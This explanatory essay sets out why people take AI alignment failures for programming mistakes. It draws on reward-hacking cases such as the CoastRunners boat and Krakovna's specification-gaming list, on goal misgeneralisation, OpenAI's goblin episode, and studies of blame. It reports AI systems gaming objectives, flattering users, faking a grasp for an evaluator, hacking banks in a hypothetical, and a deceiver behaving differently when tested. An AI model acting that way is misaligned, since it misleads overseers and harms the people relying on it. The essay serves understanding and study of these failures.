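# Why the public takes AI alignment failures for programming mistakes, and how researchers explain them

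## How an alignment failure differs from a programming bug

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their makers and users want. In an alignment failure, a system competently pursues something else, as when a chatbot flatters people because flattery got good ratings. A bug is an error in code that people wrote, and a programmer can find and correct it there. Many people who read about an alignment failure mistake it for a bug and conclude that a programmer was careless. Researchers reply that nobody wrote most of a modern AI system's behavior. It comes from training, an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers so that its outputs score better.

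In June 2022, a newcomer to AI alignment posted a question titled *What is the difference between AI misalignment and bad programming?* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. The newcomer took the layman's view that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, so every misalignment should trace back to the code. As an example, the newcomer described a program that collects identifying information about a website's users and shares it with other users, but lacks a safety feature to keep criminals out because the programmer forgot it. The newcomer asked whether that program is misaligned or just poorly written.

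One reply compared calling an alignment failure a programming mistake to blaming bad music on bad note-playing. Better notes would have made the music good, but the diagnosis sounds odd because people expect a diagnosis to indicate what kind of fix is needed. People call a fault a programming problem if an hour of ordinary programming fixes it, a specification problem if the fix requires talking with the people the program is for, and an algorithm problem if it requires original research and some mathematics. Someone who studies algorithms would be puzzled to hear that a slow algorithm is just bad programming. The thread also said that alignment lacks both a precise enough definition of what people want and a way to build an AI that would reliably follow such a definition. Compared with those two problems, writing the code well is close to a solved problem, at least for anyone willing to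 pay a hundred times the usual price per line.

By this test, the leaking website has a bug, because adding the missing check fixes the leak. The newcomer also assumes that a computer's behaviour is always something people programmed into it, which is open to question.

### Rules that people write and numbers that training sets

When most software fails, the cause is a programming mistake. *AI risk intro 1 advanced AI might be very bad*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and describes programs of this type as "essentially executable logic". People wrote the rules Deep Blue used to search for a move, so if it had made an illegal move, they could have traced the error to the faulty instruction.

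The models behind ChatGPT and its rivals are made differently. They are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, such models learn tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. Training changes the weights to improve a measure that engineers have chosen, called the objective. This may be an error score to reduce or a reward to increase.

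A single training step is easy to follow. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, a programming tutorial, uses the sentence "not all heroes wear capes". The model receives the first four words and, at each position, gives a probability to every word that might come next. The training code then looks up how much probability the model gave to the word that really did come next, and computes the average error

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

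where $p_i$ is the probability given to the right word at position $i$ and $N$ is the number of positions. The error is small if the model was confident of the right words and large if it was not. Next the code works out, for each weight $w$, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in the helpful direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, with $\eta$ a small step size. Then it takes another text and does the same again. In the tutorial's simplified version the body of this loop is four lines long.

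Even in a very small language model, the programmer writes little of what determines the output. *microgpt*, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's guide to his own program, presents 200 lines of Python that train and run a miniature language model. Karpathy considers these lines the full algorithm and everything else in larger systems a matter of efficiency. According to a summary of the guide, The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), the program learns from 32,000 first names to predict the next character, and it has 4,192 adjustable numbers. At the start it does no better than guessing among 27 symbols, so its error is about 3.3 (the natural logarithm of 27). After 1,000 steps the error is about 2.37, which means the probability it typically gives to the right character has risen from one in 27 to roughly one in eleven. None of the 200 lines contains a rule for spelling names. Whatever the model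 has learned about spelling is stored in the 4,192 numbers, and Karpathy chose none of their final values.

Commercial systems go through the same loop on a much larger scale, then through further stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a first stage lasting weeks or months, in which a model sees billions or trillions of examples, and a second in which developers refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising others. Developers then build a product around the model, adding filters, tools and often a system prompt, the written instructions that a company places before every conversation with a chatbot.

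People write the training code, define the objective, choose the data and draft the system prompt, and they can make mistakes in any of these. But they do not write the weights or decide which patterns in the data the weights will reflect. The newcomer is right that the machine executes its code exactly, but that code mostly specifies how to multiply and add the weights. The same code would run a courteous chatbot or an abusive one, and reading it would not reveal which.

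### A habit that nobody wrote

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how engineers looked for the cause of a harmless trained behaviour. After the company released its GPT-5.1 model in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. Months later, investigators noticed that the word was concentrated in answers from the "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could choose, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

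The part of the Nerdy system prompt that OpenAI published called for playful language but did not mention goblins. The habit of mentioning them came from training, in which OpenAI used a reward to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the Nerdy setting. According to OpenAI, a rewarded habit can carry over into other situations, and it grows stronger when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training.

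OpenAI contrasts this with the usual kind of model bug, which shows up as a sharp drop in a test score and can be traced to a specific change. The repair was different too. The company retired the Nerdy setting, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun, so OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to reduce mentions of goblins. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) quotes the commentator Ethan Mollick, who spotted the instruction and assumed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot.

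This account comes from OpenAI and relies on its internal data. If it is right, nobody programmed the goblins, but people did design the reward that favoured them, which OpenAI says they did "unknowingly".

### Four places where things go wrong

"Somebody made a mistake" could describe several quite different situations, and an engineer called in to help would do something different in each.

| Where the fault lies | Example | What an engineer finds on looking | What a repair takes |
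|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | The website program that lets criminals in | A wrong line, or a missing one | Correct the line and test again; if it belonged to the training code, retrain as well |
| A wrong objective | The reward that favoured goblins | Code that runs as intended, and a score that goes up for something nobody wanted | Change the objective or the data, retrain, and watch for the next loophole |
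| A correct objective, a wrong learned goal | An agent that follows a bad guide | Correct code, a correct objective and good scores in training; trouble only in new situations | More varied training, in which the wanted goal and the learned one lead to different behaviour |
| Faulty instructions or settings in use | A system prompt that asks for the wrong thing | A sentence or setting that a person can read | Edit it without retraining, then check how the model responds to the new wording |

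A wrong objective typically leads to reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, in which the system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. In the textbook case, a boat-racing program piled up points without finishing the race. Chatbots are a more familiar example. CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, points out that an assistant rewarded for users' satisfaction may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Such an assistant has working code and pursues its objective well, but the objective was badly defined.

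The third row is the least intuitive, because there the objective is right as well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent in a simulated world that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. It did not know the order at the start of a round, but an expert bot walked the right route, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then swapped the expert for a bot that always took a wrong route. The agent followed this one too, steering skilfully round the obstacles and collecting one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. During training it had received points only for the correct order. Following the bot was a learned proxy goal, something a system comes to pursue because it went along with a good score in training. Goal misgeneralisation is the name for what happened next: a system that behaved well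 in training competently pursues its proxy in new situations. (The best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin.)

Shah and colleagues explain formally why an engineer can't catch this by checking the score. Two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can get the same score on the training data and differ only on data the model has not seen. Which one training produces depends on the kinds of solution the network learns easily and on chance, including the random values the weights start with, rather than on any line of code.

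An alignment failure differs from a plain breakdown because the system remains competent. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which they class as a loss of ability rather than a wrong goal. The usual way to fix a loss of ability is to build a better model, but that can make an alignment failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned but biased measure of reward. Improving its model of the world makes the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

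More varied training sometimes works. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. When it was trained only on rounds of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept collecting shields in longer rounds even after the monsters were gone. Training on rounds of 100 steps fixed this. But developers first have to anticipate the missing situation or discover it by chance.

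The rows of the table overlap in practice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a wrong objective and a wrong learned goal can occur together. Instructions can also go wrong the same way training can. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of simple sums, each with exactly two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" The instructions told it to answer once it knew all the values, but in every example it had asked a question first.

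### The argument that misalignment is a kind of bug

Not everyone accepts that alignment failures are a separate category from programming bugs. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a blog essay, imagines a military drone that shoots a child, either because it cannot aim or because it learned to shoot people in hats. In the second case, all the soldiers in its training data wore hats, and the child was wearing one too. The essay calls the drone misaligned only in the second case. A reader asked in the comments why any departure from ideal behaviour, including "old school buggy code", should not count as an alignment issue.

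Yoav Hollander founded Foretellix, a company that checks the safety of self-driving systems, and earlier helped develop a standard method for testing computer chips. In *Spec bugs* (2025), he defines a specification bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In a July 2026 forum post, *When is misalignment just a bug?* (Foretellix, 2026), he argues that most of the alignment failures seen so far have a similar structure, and that engineers can find and fix them with existing testing methods.

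Hollander's list includes goal misgeneralisation. He imagines a medical AI trained on cases where a doctor tended to be present when the patient was seriously ill. It learned to be careful when a doctor is watching instead of when the illness is severe. Testers who vary severity and supervision separately and try every combination will include a severe case with no doctor in the room and see the system cut corners. Hollander considers this the kind of gap in test coverage that car and chip testers deal with all the time.

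Hollander does not claim that bugs and misalignment are the same thing. A medical AI that misses a rare disease because its training data included no cases of it has a bug but is not misaligned. He also treats strategic deception as a separate case, in which a system recognises that it is being tested and adapts its behaviour to the testers. His method has trouble here, as a reader argued under the LessWrong copy of the post, *When is misalignment just a bug*. With a capable enough deceiver, the reader wrote, the only difference that matters is whether it is being tested, and no test can show what happens outside tests. Hollander conceded that testing a finished system is not enough against such an adversary. He hopes that deception would develop gradually, so that engineers could catch it half-formed in earlier saved versions of the model, but he admits that this fails if the behaviour can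 arise all at once.

Hollander's argument gives little support to someone who thinks the programmers were careless. His example of a specification bug is a delivery robot that stood still and so kept a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Nobody had written down that a robot doing nothing can be unsafe, because nobody had thought of it. He calls such bugs "obvious after discovery, impossible to enumerate before it". The repairs he proposes are mostly those in the table's middle rows, which are to work out what was really wanted, write it down, and train and test again. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how broadly to use the word "bug". The rest is his practical claim that patient, systematic testing would remove more of these failures than alignment researchers tend to assume. This seems reasonable for systems that are not trying to fool the tester, and it means a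 company that did not test could still be to blame.

Other sceptics object to the talk of goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another granted that a model may be only a simulator of language, but said it can still take harmful actions that no human intended, and called this pursuing a goal. Shah and colleagues use the word similarly. Their definition depends on whether a system's behaviour fits a goal, and does not require the system to have desires.

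### Three things researchers call alignment

Researchers cause some of the confusion themselves by using "alignment" for three different aims, which Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish in *Position*. In the first sense, an AI is aligned if it reliably does the task people give it, and any shortfall from the best possible output counts as misalignment. In the second, a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful trends in society, even when it works as its designers intended. A recommendation system that gets clicks and causes addiction would be misaligned in this sense. The third sense is the oldest use of "AI alignment" and concerns future systems that might pursue undesirable goals so capably that people lose control of them.

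These aims can conflict. Jha and colleagues give the example of work that makes models invent fewer facts. It serves the first aim, but it may worry people who hold the third because it also makes the models more capable. They also urge researchers to tell policymakers and other non-technical audiences which aim they have in mind. The newcomer on LessWrong needed to know this too, because a website program that lets criminals in is merely broken under the third aim but close to misaligned under the first, if one calls it an AI at all.

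## Why people assume the programmers made a mistake

Many people think of a chatbot as a store of answers that somebody put there. The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, asked Americans what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If each person could choose only one option, about two thirds believed that the answer existed before anyone asked the question. If chatbots worked in either of these ways, someone would have to have entered or written any bad answer they gave.

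*Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), which presents a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, includes a card that corrects the idea that a language model is a database. A model picks up knowledge from the texts it sees in training, but it does not store all those texts or keep a list of the facts in them, and it cannot look anything up on its own. The card adds that a chatbot may now also search the web, but the answer the model predicts may not match what the search finds. People who see a chatbot list its web sources are seeing a kind of lookup, which may help the database idea persist.

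Folk theories are what researchers call the informal, often half-conscious explanations that people use to make sense of a technology. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), user studies have found people confusing generating an answer with searching for one. The term doesn't imply a lack of education, and a researcher or policymaker can hold a folk theory and a technical account at the same time.

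Regular use does little to correct these ideas. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average. People who use AI every day got 49% right, though 82% of them said they understood the basics. These scores are close to what guessing would produce, but they may partly reflect people admitting doubt. An earlier round, which the Rutgers RAD Collaboratory describes, let people answer "not sure", and the new round may have done so too.

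People also underestimate what AI systems can do on their own. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 US adults when AI would be able to do various things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the survey, which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Just under half knew that AI can already deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. The rest may have thought these things impossible, expected them in some years' time, or been unsure. If they then read that an AI system deceived somebody, they may well conclude that a person was behind it, because they don't know that AI can do this on its own.

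### How the belief leads to a careless programmer

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company's chatbot told a patient to stop taking a medicine he needed. A reader who shares the LessWrong newcomer's view of computers might reason as follows:

1. A computer does only what people have told it to do.
2. This one gave dangerous advice.
3. So somebody told it to give dangerous advice.
4. The company cannot have wanted that.
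5. So somebody told it to by mistake.

The programmer-error reading is the belief that an alignment failure shows only that the programmers were careless or incompetent. The reasoning that leads to it is reconstructed here from what people say they believe about computers, but nobody seems to have studied whether actual readers reason this way.

The problem is that "told" changes meaning between the first line and the third. In the first, it covers any code the machine executes, so the line is true even of a chatbot. In the third, it means instructing the machine to behave in this particular way. The difference hardly matters for a program like Deep Blue, but it matters here because the advice to the patient came from trained weights, which nobody wrote. Picturing the chatbot as a database hides the difference, because the third line then sounds like a plain statement that someone typed in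 the wrong advice.

People assume the programmers made a mistake because, with ordinary software, they usually did. When a shop's website charges a customer twice, or an app crashes after an update, the company fixes a bug and the trouble stops. Anyone who has used a computer for twenty years has seen hundreds of such failures, and nearly all of them came from faulty code. An alignment failure looks much the same from outside, since users complain, the company apologizes, and an update follows. A user cannot tell whether the company corrected a line of code or, as OpenAI did with the goblins, changed the training.

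Hindsight also makes the programmers seem careless, because once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable. To anyone who has read about the goblins, it seems obvious that OpenAI should have checked whether its reward favoured the word "goblin". But OpenAI would have had to check every word in the dictionary, because it didn't know in advance which one would be a problem.

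*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) offers some support for this. It reports three studies with a total of 1,153 US participants. In the second, 406 people read about a hospital where an AI system that assesses emergency patients classes a woman with signs of a heart attack as non-critical. She waits eight hours, and then in one version she sees a doctor and gets medication, while in the other she dies. The developer's work is the same in both versions, but average blame for the developer, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose from 4.16 to 4.63 when she died. Blame for the hospital rose more, from 4.40 to 5.16. The third study, with 538 people, gave similar results.

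The effect on the developer is small, and it isn't purely hindsight. Some participants may have reasonably thought that worse harm deserves more blame. But participants still judged the same engineering more harshly because of something that happened after it was finished.

### How the same belief leads to a plot

The first three lines stay the same if the reader has a different belief in the fourth, such as that the company would do anything for money or that its owner wants to spread his opinions. The fifth line then becomes "so somebody told it to on purpose". This is the deliberate-design reading, the belief that an AI system behaves badly because someone built it to.

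Both readings assume that the behaviour comes from code the programmers wrote, and they differ only over whether the makers were incompetent or malicious. A company therefore can't easily correct either reading by saying that it never intended the behaviour. Readers who trust the company will take this as an admission of incompetence, while those who distrust it will think it is lying. Neither group has any reason to consider whether training produced the behaviour, because both already have an explanation that fits.

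Readers who suspect that a behavior was deliberate are sometimes partly right. OpenAI did want ChatGPT's Nerdy personality to be playful, but it didn't intend the references to goblins.

In their first study, Lima and colleagues described a software firm that lets an AI system decide whom to hire. The system rejects Taylor, a junior developer. Some of the 209 participants read no reason for the rejection, others read that she lacked experience, and others read that the system rejected her because she is a woman. Blame for the system's developer averaged 3.51 when participants read no reason and 5.25 when they read the sexist one. Blame for the AI system was nearly the same in both cases, at 3.25 and 3.18.

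So when the machine appeared prejudiced, participants blamed the people behind it. Lima and colleagues suggest that people see machines as less prejudiced because machines seem to lack the kind of mind that could hold a prejudice. The result fits the deliberate-design and programmer-error readings about equally well, since a developer might have written a sexist rule or might have failed to notice that the system had learned one. The researchers did not ask participants which they assumed. The story also made a written rule seem more likely. The researchers point out that real hiring systems that discriminated against women mostly did so without basing the decision directly on gender.

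### Whom people blame in experiments

Lima and colleagues also asked participants to explain their blame ratings for the AI system in a sentence or two. These explanations bear more directly on the programmer-error reading than the ratings do. The researchers sorted 993 usable answers into four groups, and an answer could belong to more than one. They then estimated how much each kind of reason went with higher or lower blame, on the same 0-to-6 scale.

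| Reason in the participant's answer | Answers | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine made the decision, or is to blame | 417 | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
| A machine cannot be blamed | 174 | −1.36 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| People programmed it | 443 | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| People should have supervised it, or used it badly | 194 | +0.10 | −0.36 | +0.45 |

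Programming was the most common reason, given in about 45% of the answers. One participant wrote that "the system was just acting based on how it was programmed", which is almost exactly the newcomer's belief. But the 45% also includes answers in which participants said only that humans developed the AI, and any alignment researcher would agree with that. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people think the programmers made a mistake.

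In the third study, the researchers tried to change this belief by having some participants read an extra passage, which said that the hospital's system had learned from past decisions without explicit rules from its developers. All participants then rated how much control the developer had over the decision, whether the system was programmed to make it, and whether the developer had explicitly programmed it. The extra passage accounted for about 1% of the variation in the answers and had no clear effect on blame. Lima and colleagues treat the attempt as a failure, although the result they report is statistically significant by the usual threshold. They suspect that such beliefs are hard to change. However, the passage was only two sentences in the middle of a story about a hospital, and fuller explanations may work better.

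Other experiments have used stories that look more like alignment failures. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) asked 50 people about a user who tells an AI system to make money. The system does so by hacking into bank accounts, which the user never suggested. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's part in causing the losses at 80 and the user's at 42. In a second version, the user ordered the hacking, and participants rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. In a third, the AI worked out that money would give it more influence in society and decided to hack the banks without being asked for anything. Participants rated it at 78, almost the same as in the first version, where it chose only the method.

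None of those three stories includes the AI's developer. When Carro and Lagnado added one in a later experiment with about 160 people, participants treated it as a major cause. In the version where the user asked only for money, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants rated the developer as about as much a cause as the AI, even though the AI did the hacking. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI mostly stayed the same. In the other version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer knew from its own tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants judged this developer about as severely as the one that skipped the tests.

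Both stories described explicitly what the developer had done wrong. People's responses to them show that people readily hold a careless or ruthless developer responsible for what an AI does. They don't show that people infer carelessness when they hear only about the failure, which is the inference people make when they take an alignment failure for a programmer's mistake.

There is also evidence against the idea that outsiders naturally blame the programmers. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Users with a background in computer science, or with a lot of practice, treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices took it for something the model had done of its own accord, and found it uncanny and frightening. If this holds more widely, people need some familiarity with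 ordinary software before they reach for the programmer-error reading, and those who know least about computers may make a different mistake, which is to see a will of its own in every odd answer. (Treating a response as an error does not amount to accusing anyone of carelessness, though, so the fit is loose.)

That other mistake has consequences too. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. Calling it autonomous made AI seem more threatening than calling it sentient did, but had no effect on the policies people preferred. The reactions they summarise do not include blame. Their result is a reason for caution when explaining alignment failures, because a reader who stops blaming a careless programmer may instead imagine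 a machine that has escaped human control.

None of these surveys and experiments directly measured whether people attribute alignment failures to programming mistakes, so nobody can say how common that belief is. To measure it, researchers would have to describe an alignment failure without saying what the developers did, then ask people how it came about, with a programming mistake, a deliberate choice and an unintended result of training among the possible answers. The existing evidence indicates that most people have a mistaken picture of how chatbots work, that many mention programming unprompted when they explain whom they blame, and that they hold developers responsible for much of the harm.

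### When the makers are to blame

Telling people that nobody wrote an AI's behaviour, and that it came out of training, is often accurate, but a company's lawyers could also use this explanation to deflect blame after an accident. Legal scholars and philosophers have long worried about this. Lima and colleagues describe two versions of the worry. One is that AI systems may become "responsibility shields", which absorb blame that belongs to people. The other is the responsibility gap, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a machine that learns and acts with some independence.

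To test what happens to the blame people put on an AI, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases each. In one case an AI system deleted a business's data, and in another it leaked a confidential manuscript. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One of them gave it 65% for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35%, but added that it could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it to.

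The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the same figures for the leaked manuscript, which were 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They ended up far apart:

| | Victim | Company | User | Leaked away from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
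| First juror | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 |
| Second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 |
| Third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 |

The last column shows what Nguyen and colleagues call blame leakage, $L = a - \Delta_D$, where $a$ is the share of fault the juror first gave the AI and $\Delta_D$ is the rise in the company's share. The first juror moved all of the AI's fault to the company. The second raised every share proportionally. The third gave the company less fault than before and the victim more. In a real trial, the victim might have lost compensation as a result.

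In 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault (73%), at least part of that fault moved to the victim or the user. This count assumes that the company should have taken all of it, a standard Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to, so the 73% doesn't measure injustice. If the fair outcome is to raise everyone's share in proportion, as the second juror did, the victim or the user still took too much in 26 of 95 judgements (27%). Even the lower figure means that blaming the AI sometimes reduces the company's share of the blame.

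Lima and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their participants who blamed the machine also blamed its developer slightly more, and they conclude that their findings do not support the fear that developers will escape blame. But the two experiments measured blame differently. Lima and colleagues had people rate each party on a separate scale, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less. The mock jurors had to make their shares add up to 100%. Newspaper readers are like Lima's participants, because they can be angry with everybody at once. A court that must divide damages is closer to the mock jurors, so there is a real danger that blaming the machine will shield the developer there.

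The main reply to "the AI did it" is that people are often responsible for conduct they did not program or choose. Nguyen and colleagues set out two legal models. The first treats the AI like an employee. If a delivery driver negligently causes an accident at work, the employer is usually liable. In a Pennsylvania case they cite, a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. A company generally can't escape liability by saying that its driver made his own decisions, and on this view it shouldn't be able to escape by saying the same about its AI. Otherwise it would have a reason to replace workers with software just to avoid liability.

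Under the second model, the AI resembles a product. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove negligence. In 1944 the Californian judge Roger Traynor defended this approach, arguing that a manufacturer can insure itself against the risk and spread the cost among the public. The European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, according to Nguyen and colleagues, but no US jurisdiction has yet passed such a rule for AI. Under strict liability, the victim's case doesn't require a faulty line of code.

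Liability determines who pays, but not whether the makers deserve moral blame. In a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, people judge blame by considering whether a party caused the harm, whether it intended to and, if not, whether it was obliged and able to prevent the harm. The mock jurors mostly reasoned this way. When they thought two parties had both caused harm unintentionally, but one was more obliged or more able to prevent it, they gave that party at least as much of the fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have produced 58%.

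None of those questions is about who wrote the behaviour. A company that trains a model on a badly chosen reward and sells it has helped to cause what the model does, usually without intending it. By releasing the model to the public, it has arguably taken on an obligation to prevent harm. The dispute is then mostly about whether it could have done so. If the company ran no tests, or ignored the results, it could have prevented the harm and people are right to blame it. Blame is even easier to assign for faulty code and badly written instructions, because a person could have read them and seen the problem.

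Blame is harder to assign when no known test would have revealed the fault, perhaps because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. The programmers were not careless in such cases, since even the most careful programmer would have missed the fault. A company can still be to blame for releasing a system it knew it could not check, but that is a complaint about a decision by managers, and better programming would not have resolved it.

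## The boat race: an AI that scored points without finishing

The best-known alignment failure was obvious to anyone who watched the screen. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that they should finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course.

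OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and the training code adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The reward was the game's score. Clark and Amodei write that they assumed a high score would go with finishing the race, so they included CoastRunners in an internal set of tests for racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

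The training code had worked correctly, and the agent had become very good at collecting points. OpenAI had chosen points as the objective, but nobody there had programmed the agent to circle or expected it to.

### Why explainers keep using the boat

Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, said he would be remiss not to open his talk with "this weird boat racing game". CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, also uses the boat as its first example. The boat makes a good opening example because everybody knows what a race is for, so a viewer needs no mathematics to see that circling in a lagoon is wrong. The boat is also clearly skilful, which makes it hard to dismiss as broken.

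Because a single odd game could be a fluke, Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, gathered cases from several scattered collections into one list. She included only clear hacks, not solutions that were merely poor. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list from April 2024, has 62 entries. In one, a man rewarded his robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. In another, a program that repairs other programs had to fix one that sorted lists. It made that program return an empty list, which counted as sorted.

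Krakovna meant the list as a resource for research and discussion. A reviewer of the forum copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI* called such examples a "valuable shortcut when explaining safety problems", because they prove that this kind of thing can go wrong.

Two years later, in *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind blamed this kind of behavior on the way people specify a task, not on a flaw in the learning algorithm. For someone who designs algorithms, they said, a loophole is even a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to reach its objective. They compared it with a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that surprised human experts and helped win a game. Whether such inventiveness produces a brilliant move or a useless trick depends on whether the objective is right. They concluded that people will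 have to get better at specifying tasks as agents get better at finding unexpected solutions.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* thought an algorithm designer would take this to mean that the problem was somebody else's. Krakovna agreed that the article could have told algorithm designers more clearly what to do.

Robert Miles took the list to a wider audience through his YouTube channel on AI safety, which he described on the Machine Ethics Podcast episode *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* as aimed more at the general public. One of his videos presents nine of the cases. He has said that he picked the most interesting ones and that the effect happens all the time. He also narrates Rational Animations' *Specification gaming* (2023), an animated film covering some of DeepMind's examples. It compares objectives to exams, which are meant to measure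 understanding but which students can pass by cramming or cheating. Its conclusion is that every objective people write down is "leaky" in this way, and that the leaks become more dangerous as AI moves from simulated blocks to hospitals and stock markets.

### "Just reward finishing"

Most people who hear about the boat suggest rewarding it for finishing the race instead. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), part of the teaching material for an alignment textbook, asks students whether "directly rewarding race completion" would have avoided the exploit. In this game it would have, because a boat circling in a lagoon would earn nothing.

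There is a practical difficulty, which is that an untrained agent moves more or less at random. It may never reach the finishing line by chance, and then it has no reward to learn from. Engineers often deal with this by adding smaller rewards along the way, which they call reward shaping. This is safe if they do it carefully. Let $\Phi(s)$ measure how far round the course the boat is when the game is in state $s$. If every move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns the change in $\Phi$, then the total for a whole trip is

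$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

and a boat that comes back to where it started has gained nothing. (The full version also allows for later rewards counting less than earlier ones.) Krakovna and colleagues call such rewards potential-based and note that other kinds can change which strategy is best. The CoastRunners targets paid out on every lap of the lagoon and never took anything back. Krakovna's list has an older case from 1998, in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around the goal.

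The obvious repair is right, and engineers know how to make it, but it fixes only the boat. In a 2018 experiment on the list, the agent's aim was to reach a goal, and its designer let it change its own body. It grew extremely long legs and fell forward onto the goal. Another experimenter wanted a robot arm to slide a block to a certain position on a table, and the arm moved the table. Both systems achieved the result their designers had asked for, but in a way the designers had not thought to rule out.

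Fixing one flaw in an objective can also leave others. In a stacking task, researchers wanted a robot to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better objective would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to forget one of these conditions, even though each is obvious once mentioned.

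Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent imitate people or learn from people's judgements of its attempts, because they did not expect better rules alone to solve the problem. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Within a year, an experiment with human feedback produced a similar failure. People judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it.

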